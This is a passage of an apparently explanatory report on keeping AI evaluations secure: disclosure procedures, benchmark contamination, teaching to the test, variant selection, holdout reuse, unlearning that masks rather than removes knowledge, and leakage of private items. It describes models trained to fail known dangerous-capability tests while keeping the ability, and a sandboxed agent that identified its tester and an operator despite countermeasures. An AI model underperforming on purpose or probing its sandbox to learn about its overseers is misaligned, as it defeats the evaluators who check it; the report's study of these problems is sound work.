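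Withholding the full paper therefore gave little protection on the two simpler tools. The result is narrower than it appears from the scores, however. The test of the closed-source tool measured whether its output consisted of chemically valid molecules, not whether they had any biological effect. The agents may also have seen some of the original work in training. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN.

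Muthupandiyan and colleagues studied tools rather than test sets, giving the agents the training data and withholding the software. Government testers often do the reverse, publishing the harness and withholding the questions. The study is good evidence that secret software gives weak protection, but the researchers did not test what happens when the data is secret. They suggest exploring control over data as a way to reduce misuse.

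An agent that read a description of a private test could write new questions on the same topics. Writing a correct answer key would be harder, because the agent would need the knowledge that the test measures. A model that can write the key could already pass the test, so the key gives little new information to anyone who can get that model to answer. Secrecy is most useful for questions that models still get wrong, and the number of such questions falls as models improve.

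Control over data has limits too. An AISI study published in October 2026 found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

### Who decides

A tester that withholds a flawed test also protects itself from embarrassment, because outsiders can't find the flaws. They cannot easily tell whether the tester is avoiding embarrassment or is really concerned about misuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure to make such decisions open to challenge.

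Navaie's disclosure ladder has four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted third parties, and delayed release. With delayed release, the owner immediately announces that the material exists and explains why it is restricted. The scale resembles the degrees of release that testers already use, but he attaches obligations to it.

A committee would have to approve each restriction. Its members would be the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. They would complete and sign a form with five parts:

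- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible and how serious the harm would be;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would be enough;
- which level of disclosure applies;
- the date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction. A public log would name the signatories and give the level, the review date and the kinds of material withheld, without revealing the material. Anyone could then appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the restriction has continued past its review date. A new committee would hear the appeal, with at least half of its members new to the case.

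So far this is a proposal. Navaie tested a related scoring scheme on eight published papers. The test shows that two people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that the committees would work. An outsider appealing a restriction would also have to argue that it is too broad without seeing what it covers.

The form also doesn't fully fit AISI's reasons, because misuse was only one of the institute's worries about SandboxEscapeBench. The form covers misuse, and Navaie designed the ladder for information hazards and commercial confidentiality. A tester worried mainly about questions leaking into training data would have little to write under misuse and might be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

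Navaie's procedure also makes publication the default, so a restriction fails if the committee doesn't complete the form. MLCommons, by contrast, is concerned that publication is permanent. Navaie's default does little damage if the committee mistakenly releases code or statistics. But for an answer key with real hazardous details, an incomplete form would need to delay publication, because an appeal could not reverse the release.

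## How test items reach training data

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept part of AgentHarm private because of contamination, which often begins in training. Developers train language models on corpora, very large collections of text, much of it from the internet, that can include test items. Most developers don't publish their corpora, so the direct evidence comes from the few that outsiders can search.

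### Routes into a corpus

Many test items reach training data through web crawls, in which a program copies pages from across the internet. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of internet text searchable and looked for questions from 24 widely used benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and labelled it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in a corpus. They found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that ends in 2022. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty questions in that corpus appeared with the correct answer, in the benchmark's own format.

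Newer tests show up in newer crawls. GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 graduate-level science questions, had four dirty questions in a January 2025 crawl and nine in the next crawl that Xu and colleagues checked. Counts this small vary from crawl to crawl, and MMLU's share of dirty questions fell between the same two crawls.

Some copies came from online quizzes and newer benchmarks that reuse old questions. Others came from blogs and papers that quote a question as an example, which is how AISI published its petunia task. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) advises testers to treat any test data that a crawler can reach as compromised. By that rule, AISI should no longer use the petunia task to test new models.

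Test items also reach training data through public code repositories. Programmers keep benchmarks and their solutions there, and developers use the code to train models to program. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, overlapped with widely used training corpora.

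Copies on dataset hosts, the websites where researchers share data, are harder to track because anyone who downloads a test can upload it again under another name. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that large benchmarks combining several older ones also make it harder to trace where an item came from.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model, can contain test items even after their owner has taken them offline. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset that GPT-3.5 generated. Jacovi and colleagues consider a model trained on another model's output to be as contaminated as that other model.

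Developers can also add test items to their own training data by mistake. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. At least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one of the last stages of training. Olmo's developers report scores on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the error only because the data was open, so their finding is not evidence that Olmo is more contaminated than closed models.

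### Why filters miss copies

Developers usually try to remove test items before training by searching for matching text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. These filters catch exact copies but miss reworded or translated ones.

Yang and colleagues had an AI model reword test items until a filter no longer recognised them, then trained small models on the reworded items. On GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is an extreme case because the model trained on a reworded copy of the whole test. Still, it shows that a developer's claim to have removed matching text is weak evidence that training on test items did not inflate a score.

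Spiesberger and colleagues searched a training corpus for "semantic duplicates" that had entered it unintentionally. These are training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. An AI judge found at least one for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The researchers then ran the filters that several developers had described in their model reports, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

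The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in Olmo's data is another program that does the same thing. Programmers often write that function, so any corpus with enough code would contain it. Removing every such example would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

### What memorised items do to a score

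Let *p* be the share of items that a model can answer using the ability being tested, and let *c* be the share whose answers it has memorised. The model gets every memorised item right, and a share *p* of the others:

observed score = c + (1 − c)p

If p = 40% and c = 30%, the observed score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biology knowledge. A model's true accuracy is 40%, but it scores 58% because it memorised some of the test items. Memorising one item in six would have been enough to reach 50%. The developer might then restrict the model unnecessarily. A tester comparing it with an uncontaminated older model of equal ability would also wrongly report 18 points of progress.

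Whether the alarm is false depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the answers are themselves dangerous, a model that has memorised them can give them to anyone who asks the right question. But a test usually samples a much larger body of knowledge, and memorising 30% of the sample makes the model no better at the thousands of questions not on the test.

The formula also assumes that the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest. Let *q* be the share of memorised items that the model could have solved anyway. The score is p + c(1 − q), which equals the first formula when q = p. With p = 40% and c = 30%, the score is 52% if q is 60% and 70% if q is zero. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so the first formula may overstate how much memorisation raises scores on such tests.

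A tester who knew *c* could calculate p = (score − c) / (1 − c), but without the training data, *c* is a guess. *DCR* (2025) estimates a contamination risk of 36.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8k and multiplies the model's score by one minus the risk, which reduces it from 59.5% to 38.0%. If the risk were equal to *c*, the first formula would give almost the same result, about 37%. The two corrections diverge at high scores. For a score of 90% and a contamination level of 30%, multiplication gives 63% and the first formula gives about 86%. The choice of correction could therefore determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

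### A fresh copy of an old test

Another way to estimate contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People at Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The researchers released their evaluation code and kept the problems private, much as AISI does.

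The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When people were shown five problems and asked which one came from GSM1k, they picked correctly 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

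Some models still did worse on it, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the correlation was only 0.36, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

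The leading models of 2024 had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models' developers had been more careful, but thought it more likely that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

This is consistent with the formula, under which a contaminated score exceeds the true one by c(1 − p). A model that can already solve 95% of the problems gains only 1.5 points from memorising 30% of them, so a strong model may have memorised many problems even if the gap is small. The gain is much larger on a test that models often fail, and dangerous-capability testers most need to protect those questions. Larger models may also memorise more. Angulo and colleagues, whose classification of contamination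 follows, cite a 2025 study of machine translation by Kocyigit and colleagues in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

### Types of contamination that privacy does not stop

GSM1k kept its problems out of training data, but a private item can still be contaminated if the model has learned something else that reveals the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which remedy fails to stop it. Four happen in training, and the table applies each to a biology question set and a cyber challenge.

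| Type | What the model saw in training | Biology question set | Cyber challenge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | A quiz site posts a question with its answer | A player posts the challenge with its solution | Keep items private; remove copies from training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | The model has read the paper from which an expert wrote the question | The model has read a public report on the flaw that the challenge reuses | Track sources; write items that no single source answers |
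| Temporal | How things turned out | The item asks for a prediction about an experiment whose result is already public | The item asks for a hidden flaw in old software, and the maker has since announced it | Use only outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many items built to the same pattern | The wrong options follow a familiar pattern that gives them away | The challenge follows a standard competition template | Change details that should not matter and compare scores |

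In acquired contamination, the fifth type, the model gets the answer during the test run itself, for instance by finding it online.

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private set prevents only direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, because they classify contamination as direct rather than derivative if keeping the item private would have prevented the exposure. A reworded copy of a test question therefore counts as direct, and the paper the question was based on counts as derivative. The useful question is whether the other types of contamination are serious enough to undermine a private test.

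Whether derivative material in training data contaminates a test depends on the ability being tested. Angulo and colleagues say that earlier exposure is contamination only if it lets the model succeed without using the claimed ability. If a biology test measures whether a model can pass on published facts to a novice, remembering a paper is the ability being tested. If the test is meant to show whether the model can diagnose an unfamiliar laboratory failure, remembering the paper inflates the score. Similarly, a model that exploits a software flaw by recalling a public report has shown that it can exploit known flaws, which matters for security, but not that it can find new ones.

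Temporal contamination is a bigger problem for cyber challenges that reuse old flaws than for ordinary biology questions, whose answers were settled long before anyone wrote the test. A tester can avoid both derivative and temporal contamination by using an unpublished flaw. However, as the previous section explained, a test environment containing such a flaw is among the most dangerous test material to leak, so it may need the strictest security.

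### Whether a private half stays clean

The strongest evidence on distributional contamination comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who trained models on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories, and measured their scores on the other half. Olmo 3 scored 66.0% before training. After training on exact copies of 125 items, it scored 87.9% on those items and 87.3% on the 125 it had not trained on. Training on semantic duplicates had almost the same effect.

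AgentHarm's public and private items came from one pool, so comparing scores on the two parts may not reveal contamination. If contamination raised both scores together, as in MuSR, the comparison would not detect it. The comparison would work if the effect were like that in MBPP, where training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 points on the other.

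Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on items with no duplicates. The duplicates made up 5% of the examples, which is still probably more contamination than most developers would allow. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a drop in the clean model's score during training.

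The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. After training on MuSR items, Olmo 3 did no better on TrueDetective, another mystery-story test, although it scored so close to chance there that a small gain would be hard to see. But training on duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. If limited transfer is usual, a private test written independently of any public one should be better protected than the private part of a single set of items split into public and private parts.

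The claim by Angulo and colleagues is too strong for an entirely private test. AISI's chemistry and biology sets, for example, have no public half from which a model could learn their patterns. They might still share a format with public tests such as WMDP, so privacy reduces distributional contamination but does not rule it out.

Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers measure contamination by deciding in advance which details to change, such as names and numbers, and reporting scores on both the original and altered questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) made a similar comparison on GSM8k. The gap in reasoning errors was 6% for Gemma 2 2B and about 1% for GPT-4o. Two models did 2% better on the altered questions, so such gaps can vary for reasons other than contamination. This method would be harder to use in biology, because changing an organism or a reagent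 can change the right answer.

The classification is new and lightly tested. Two people who had not helped to design it applied it to 41 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Their agreement on the eight things they recorded ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the lowest scores arose because almost no document mentioned the relevant type of contamination. Of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues analysed, 5% fully described a control against direct contamination, and none covered all five types.

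### Cheaper protection for public items

Testers who let outsiders read their items can reduce direct contamination in several ways, but none of these prevents a model from learning the sources, outcomes or patterns behind an item.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's owner includes with the items. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Testers can also check whether a model reproduces it. The method fails if a blogger quotes a question without the string, an AI model rewords the question, or the developer never runs the search. BIG-bench has a canary, but Jacovi and colleagues report that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the practice has not spread and that MMLU and three other popular benchmarks have no canary.

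A canary can also help detect a leak of private items. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same canary string in its public repository and on every private item. If a model reproduces the string, its developer may have trained on the public repository, or the private items may have leaked. The paper would infer a leak if the developer never had access to the repository, but this is hard to establish when the repository is public. A separate string for the private items would distinguish the two cases more directly.

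To watermark a test, its owner has an AI model rewrite the questions with a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, then checks whether a suspect model has picked up the pattern. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on data that included watermarked questions. The evidence of contamination grew stronger as the questions appeared more often in the training data and as the models' scores rose. Unlike a separate string, the pattern can survive when someone copies a question alone, but it only reveals contamination after a model has trained on the question.

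Detecting contamination without a planted signal is much harder. *Excess Separability* cites a method that examines a model's internal activity to judge whether an item was in its training data. When the item had appeared once or twice in training, the method scored 54.0 and 51.9, where guessing would score 50.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend that owners upload test items in an encrypted file and publish the password next to it. Anyone can then open the file, but a crawler collects only scrambled text. They warn against compressing the items without a password, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. The method depends on developers wanting clean test data and on nobody reposting the items in readable form. A tester could repost them by accident by publishing the full Inspect log of a run, which includes the items.

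Gated downloads also keep out crawlers, but they do not stop an approved user from uploading a copy elsewhere without a gate. A licence can forbid this, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest one that bans distributing altered versions, so that nobody may legally repost the items unencrypted. The licence gives the owner grounds to demand that a copy be taken down, but taking it down does not remove the items from a model that has already trained on them.

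The remaining option is to replace items regularly. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and they kept a few finished problems out of the test in case the others leaked when sent to companies' models. Writing new items takes a lot of work even in grade-school maths. The team started with 2,108 problems, of which 1,419 survived an independent attempt to solve them and 1,205 reached the final test. Questions on advanced laboratory work need experts who are harder to find.

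## Teaching to the test

Teaching to the test means optimising a model for a test's items, format or style without an equal improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. Regularly replacing the items can keep them out of a model's training data, but a developer can still teach to the test without seeing any of them. For example, a developer that learned that the rubrics in a private biology test reward answers that name specific materials could train its model to name a material in every answer. The model would score higher on questions it had never seen without becoming more useful in a laboratory.

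Unlike teaching to the test, contamination requires information tied to the answers to reach the model. The two overlap when a developer trains on many questions that follow a test's pattern, which Angulo and colleagues count as distributional contamination. They don't overlap when a developer only compares the scores of several finished models and releases the best-scoring one.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI rankings. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in the 1970s, using school achievement tests as an example. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, later found that pupils' gains on the test their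 schools had prepared them for often did not carry over to another test of the same subject.

### Which way developers want the score to move

Like schools, AI developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, because they advertise the results. But on a dangerous-capability test, a high score may oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so the developer may prefer a low one. It could train a model to refuse or fail known test items while the underlying ability remains. This may be part of the "manipulation" that AISI feared in February 2024.

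This can happen without the developer intending it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that ordinary training on human feedback may teach a model that it will be penalized for revealing harmful abilities. A safe model should also refuse harmful requests, so a low score that comes from refusals does not show that the model lacks knowledge. Testers can avoid misreading such scores if the developer gives them a version of the model without safety training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this access among the advantages testers may have over attackers.

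Developers can have the opposite incentive on cyber tests. A company that sells its model to security teams may want a high score to show that the model finds software flaws, even though a high score on the same kind of test could trigger safeguards. A tester therefore can't correct for the developer's incentive without knowing whether the company cares more about showing this ability or avoiding the safeguards.

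Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task proves a model has an ability, but failing one proves very little. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of memory flaw in a public cyber test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had tuned the model to fail, but a tester who saw only the 5% result could not have ruled that out.

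### Picking the best of 20 variants

A developer can also teach to a private test through its scores. Near the end of development, a company often has several versions of a model that differ in their final training. Suppose it sends 20 of these versions, each with a true accuracy of 50%, to a tester with 100 hidden items and gets back one score for each version.

The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the company's best variant would score about 59% on average. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the best score to about 53%. If the tester gave the winning variant new items, it would score 50% on average.

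| Variants scored | Average best score, 100 items | Average best score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% |

A developer that wants a low score can instead pick the lowest-scoring variant, which averages about 41% on 100 items. If extra safeguards apply at 45% and above, a single variant has about a 14% chance of scoring below that threshold by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 variants does is about 95%.

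These figures assume the variants' errors are independent. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two variants' scores, the best of 20 averages about 55% on 100 items instead of 59%. The figures also assume all the variants are equally good. If some are better than others, the top scorer is probably one of the better ones, and choosing it is reasonable, although its score still tends to overstate its ability.

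A tester worried about low scores could record the highest score that any variant reaches, so that submitting more variants could only raise the recorded score. With 20 equally able variants, the recorded score would be about 9 points too high, but an overestimate is the safer error here. A developer could respond by submitting only one variant, which would also solve the problem. If the developer wanted a high score on a cyber test, the rule would work in its favor, and the tester would do better to report the average.

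### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by user votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site combines these votes into a score for each model. Developers can't see future prompts, so in that respect the site works like a test with hidden items.

Singh and colleagues collected records of two million of these contests and found that the site let some developers test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its 2025 release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

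The researchers simulated how much testing multiple variants would help. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, on a scale where the simulated models averaged 1,200, while a summary of the findings gives about 100 points for 10. Since testing more variants should bring a larger gain, the two figures can't both be right. The simulated variants also differed in true skill, so some of the gain came from finding a better model.

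Their experiment on the live site distinguishes chance from real differences between models more clearly. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

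Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. As the share of this data in the final training mixture rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that uses the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. This is close to a pure case of teaching to the test, because the score could double without ArenaHard's prompts appearing in training.

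Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than they expected. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They mainly propose that the site permanently publish every variant's score and cap how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. A government tester could publish how many variants it had scored for a developer without revealing anything about its questions. Readers could then estimate how much of the final score might be luck.

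### How often a tester can safely report scores

A developer can use scores to choose among finished variants, but it can also change a model repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its score. Each score then reveals a little about the hidden answers. Statisticians call this process adaptive reuse of a holdout set, and much of the theory comes from competitions in which entrants predict hidden answers and watch their positions on a leaderboard.

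Let *n* be the number of hidden items and *k* the number of scores the tester reports. If the developer fixes all *k* models before seeing any score, the largest error grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*), which rises very slowly with *k*. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that the error can grow much faster, with √(*k*/*n*), if the developer uses earlier scores to choose later models.

They demonstrated this by simulating an entrant who knows nothing about the subject. The entrant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Of the 12,000 answers, 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The combined submission appeared to do much better than chance on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000. A company submitting a model can't choose its answers one at a time like this, so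 the simulation is a worst case for AI testing.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This stops the entrant from learning from small chance fluctuations and keeps the error to at most the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the worst-case error of ordinary reporting by about 10, while the Ladder's bound rises by about 13%. They also prove that no method can bring the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

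A version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. It takes the standard deviation of the difference between two submissions' item-by-item results and divides it by the square root of the number of items. If two variants get different results on 20 of 100 items, the margin is about 4.5 points. A developer whose score rose from 50% to 53% would be told 50% again. On a dangerous-capability test, the tester could reverse the rule and report a new score only when it has clearly fallen.

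The Ladder has to track each entrant separately, which is a problem if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A government tester knows which company it is dealing with, so this is mostly a risk for public leaderboards.

Another method, Thresholdout, suits tests that have both public and private items, like AgentHarm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The tester compares a model's score on the public items with its score on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the tester reports only the public score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy reports,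 the tester stops answering.

If the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 60% on the public items and 58% on the hidden ones, the tester reports 60%. If the model scored 80% on the public items and 58% on the hidden ones, the tester would report something like 57% or 59%, and the developer would have used one unit of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries the tester can answer grows exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of large gaps stays below about *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats that quadratic limit as the method's main weakness.

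These proofs are less helpful for a test of a few hundred items. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a tester who reports on 20 submissions needs about 3,500 items to be 95% sure that the error stays within 20 percentage points. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, a tester needs more than a million items to guarantee an error of at most 10 points on 20 queries, even if only one of them reveals a large gap. AISI reported on about 600 chemistry and biology questions in 2024. However, the constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and real entrants rarely behave like the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating competition.

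For small private tests, the table above is therefore a better guide than the proofs. A tester who can tolerate about 3 points of inflation could report scores for two variants on 100 items, or for 20 variants on 1,000 items. If the developer is likely to use the scores to adjust its model, the tester should report fewer. Kaggle, the company that ran the photo competition, shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data and ranks them at the end on the rest. A government tester could do the same, using half of its items for feedback during development and the other half for the final result. Halving the set raises the standard error of each score, from 5 points to about 7 on a 100-item test.

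### Models that fail the known test

The clearest evidence on artificially low scores comes from research on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers often judge unlearning methods by how far a model's score falls on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge. They aim to make models safer, but the procedure optimises a model to fail a known test.

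In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, to two small open models. They adjusted each method until the model scored below 20% on the target test while keeping an acceptable level of general ability, which took about ten training runs for each combination of method and model. For one model, they used a version that RMU's creators had already produced. They then asked the same questions in other forms, such as different wordings and languages, and recorded the highest score. Finally, they trained the models further on ordinary web text with no special connection to the test.

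| Model and method | WMDP biology score before unlearning | After, usual format | After, best other format | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |

WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the models that scored below that had often stopped giving usable answers. The model that scored 3.0% answered only about one question in twenty, and got 59% of those right. Its twelvefold rise to 37.4% came mostly from answering more often, and it regained only about a quarter of the original model's advantage over guessing. The other three models regained almost none. The highest of several scores is also slightly inflated, for the same reason as the best of 20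 variants.

Changing the format therefore exposed only a little of the hidden knowledge, while the unrelated training exposed nearly all of it, often within 100 steps. General web text is unlikely to have retaught the models so much specialist biology, so most of the knowledge probably survived the unlearning. A tester who saw only the usual multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

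Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found a larger difference between formats. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and scored both multiple-choice and free-form answers, using a language model to check whether each free-form answer contained the correct content. The original model got 70% of free-form answers right. After one method, RMU, the model scored 27% on multiple choice, close to guessing, but still got 16% of free-form answers right. After another, NPO, it scored 28% on multiple choice and 2% on free-form answers.

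The NPO model had lost much more than its knowledge of biology. It sometimes just repeated a meaningless string over and over, and it scored 46% on a test of general knowledge where the RMU model scored 60%. The two models had nearly identical multiple-choice scores, although the RMU model still knew some of the answers and the NPO model could barely write. A model treated with a third method, ELM, gave the right free-form answer 38% of the time.

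There is also evidence that unlearning can affect questions beyond the published ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions that had been removed before release because they were too sensitive. Both times, scores on these private questions were close to those on the public ones, so the models had not simply learned to fail particular questions. But the private questions came from the same authors and used the same multiple-choice format, so this comparison could not show whether the models would also fail in another format. The same limit applies to any private set that copies a public one's format.

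A developer can lower a score without changing the model's trained parameters. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal signals while it is running. The method cut Zephyr 7B's score on WMDP's cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Users who can reach the model only through the developer's service might get no more help than the low score suggests, if the method also works on questions worded differently from the test. Anyone who obtained the model itself could run it without the added step.

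Refusal training can reverse the effect of format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B refused some questions in most of its ten attempts. With them, it almost always picked a letter, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as ones it never refused. The other model, Qwen3 8B, refused much less often than Llama even without the options. The study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some.

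Epifantsev and colleagues traced the difference to the instruction to answer with a letter. In Llama, the correct letter became much more likely within a few middle layers, while a refusal built up gradually over many layers. When they switched off the components that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This effect was modest, and it was weaker in Qwen3.

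Refusal training could cause a model to score low on open-ended questions, such as AISI's, even if it would do well on a multiple-choice version. In 2024, AISI partly guarded against this by recording separately whether a model complied and whether its answer was correct. This method detects open refusals, but not wrong answers to questions the model could have answered correctly.

To catch that, a tester could ask the same questions in several formats and retest the model after a little more training. The extra training requires the developer's permission or a copy of the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart add that training can draw out an ability only where people can supply examples of it. A tester can't write examples of an attack that no human has thought of, so low scores are hardest to check for the most surprising abilities.

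## Keeping questions private while models are tested on them

A tester can write new questions and keep them off the internet, but most leading models run only on their developers' computers. To test one of these models, the tester has to send the questions to its developer, which has the strongest interest in the score and could copy them.

### Where a private item goes

If the cupboard item were private and AISI ran it on a company's unreleased model, the harness would send the question, the opening prompt and the list of tools to the company's servers, followed by the contents of `stockroom.csv` once the model called a tool to read it. Developers' interfaces usually don't carry earlier messages over from one request to the next, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation at each step, and the company would receive the question ten times in a ten-step run.

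The answer key stays with the tester if the harness marks the answers, for example by matching text. If a model does the grading, the key goes to whichever company runs that model. By default, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers, so the key goes to the company whose model is being tested. A tester can avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own machines.

Elicitation can expose answers too. One method AISI listed in October 2024 is fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training, for example on questions and answers from the subject of the test. If the model is on the developer's servers, AISI has to upload those answers. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test to stop elicitation from inflating scores. This also means that the company doesn't receive the final test items until the final run.

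An AI agent can reveal information about the tester as well as the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. If the model behind such an agent runs on a developer's servers, whatever the agent discovers passes through those servers.

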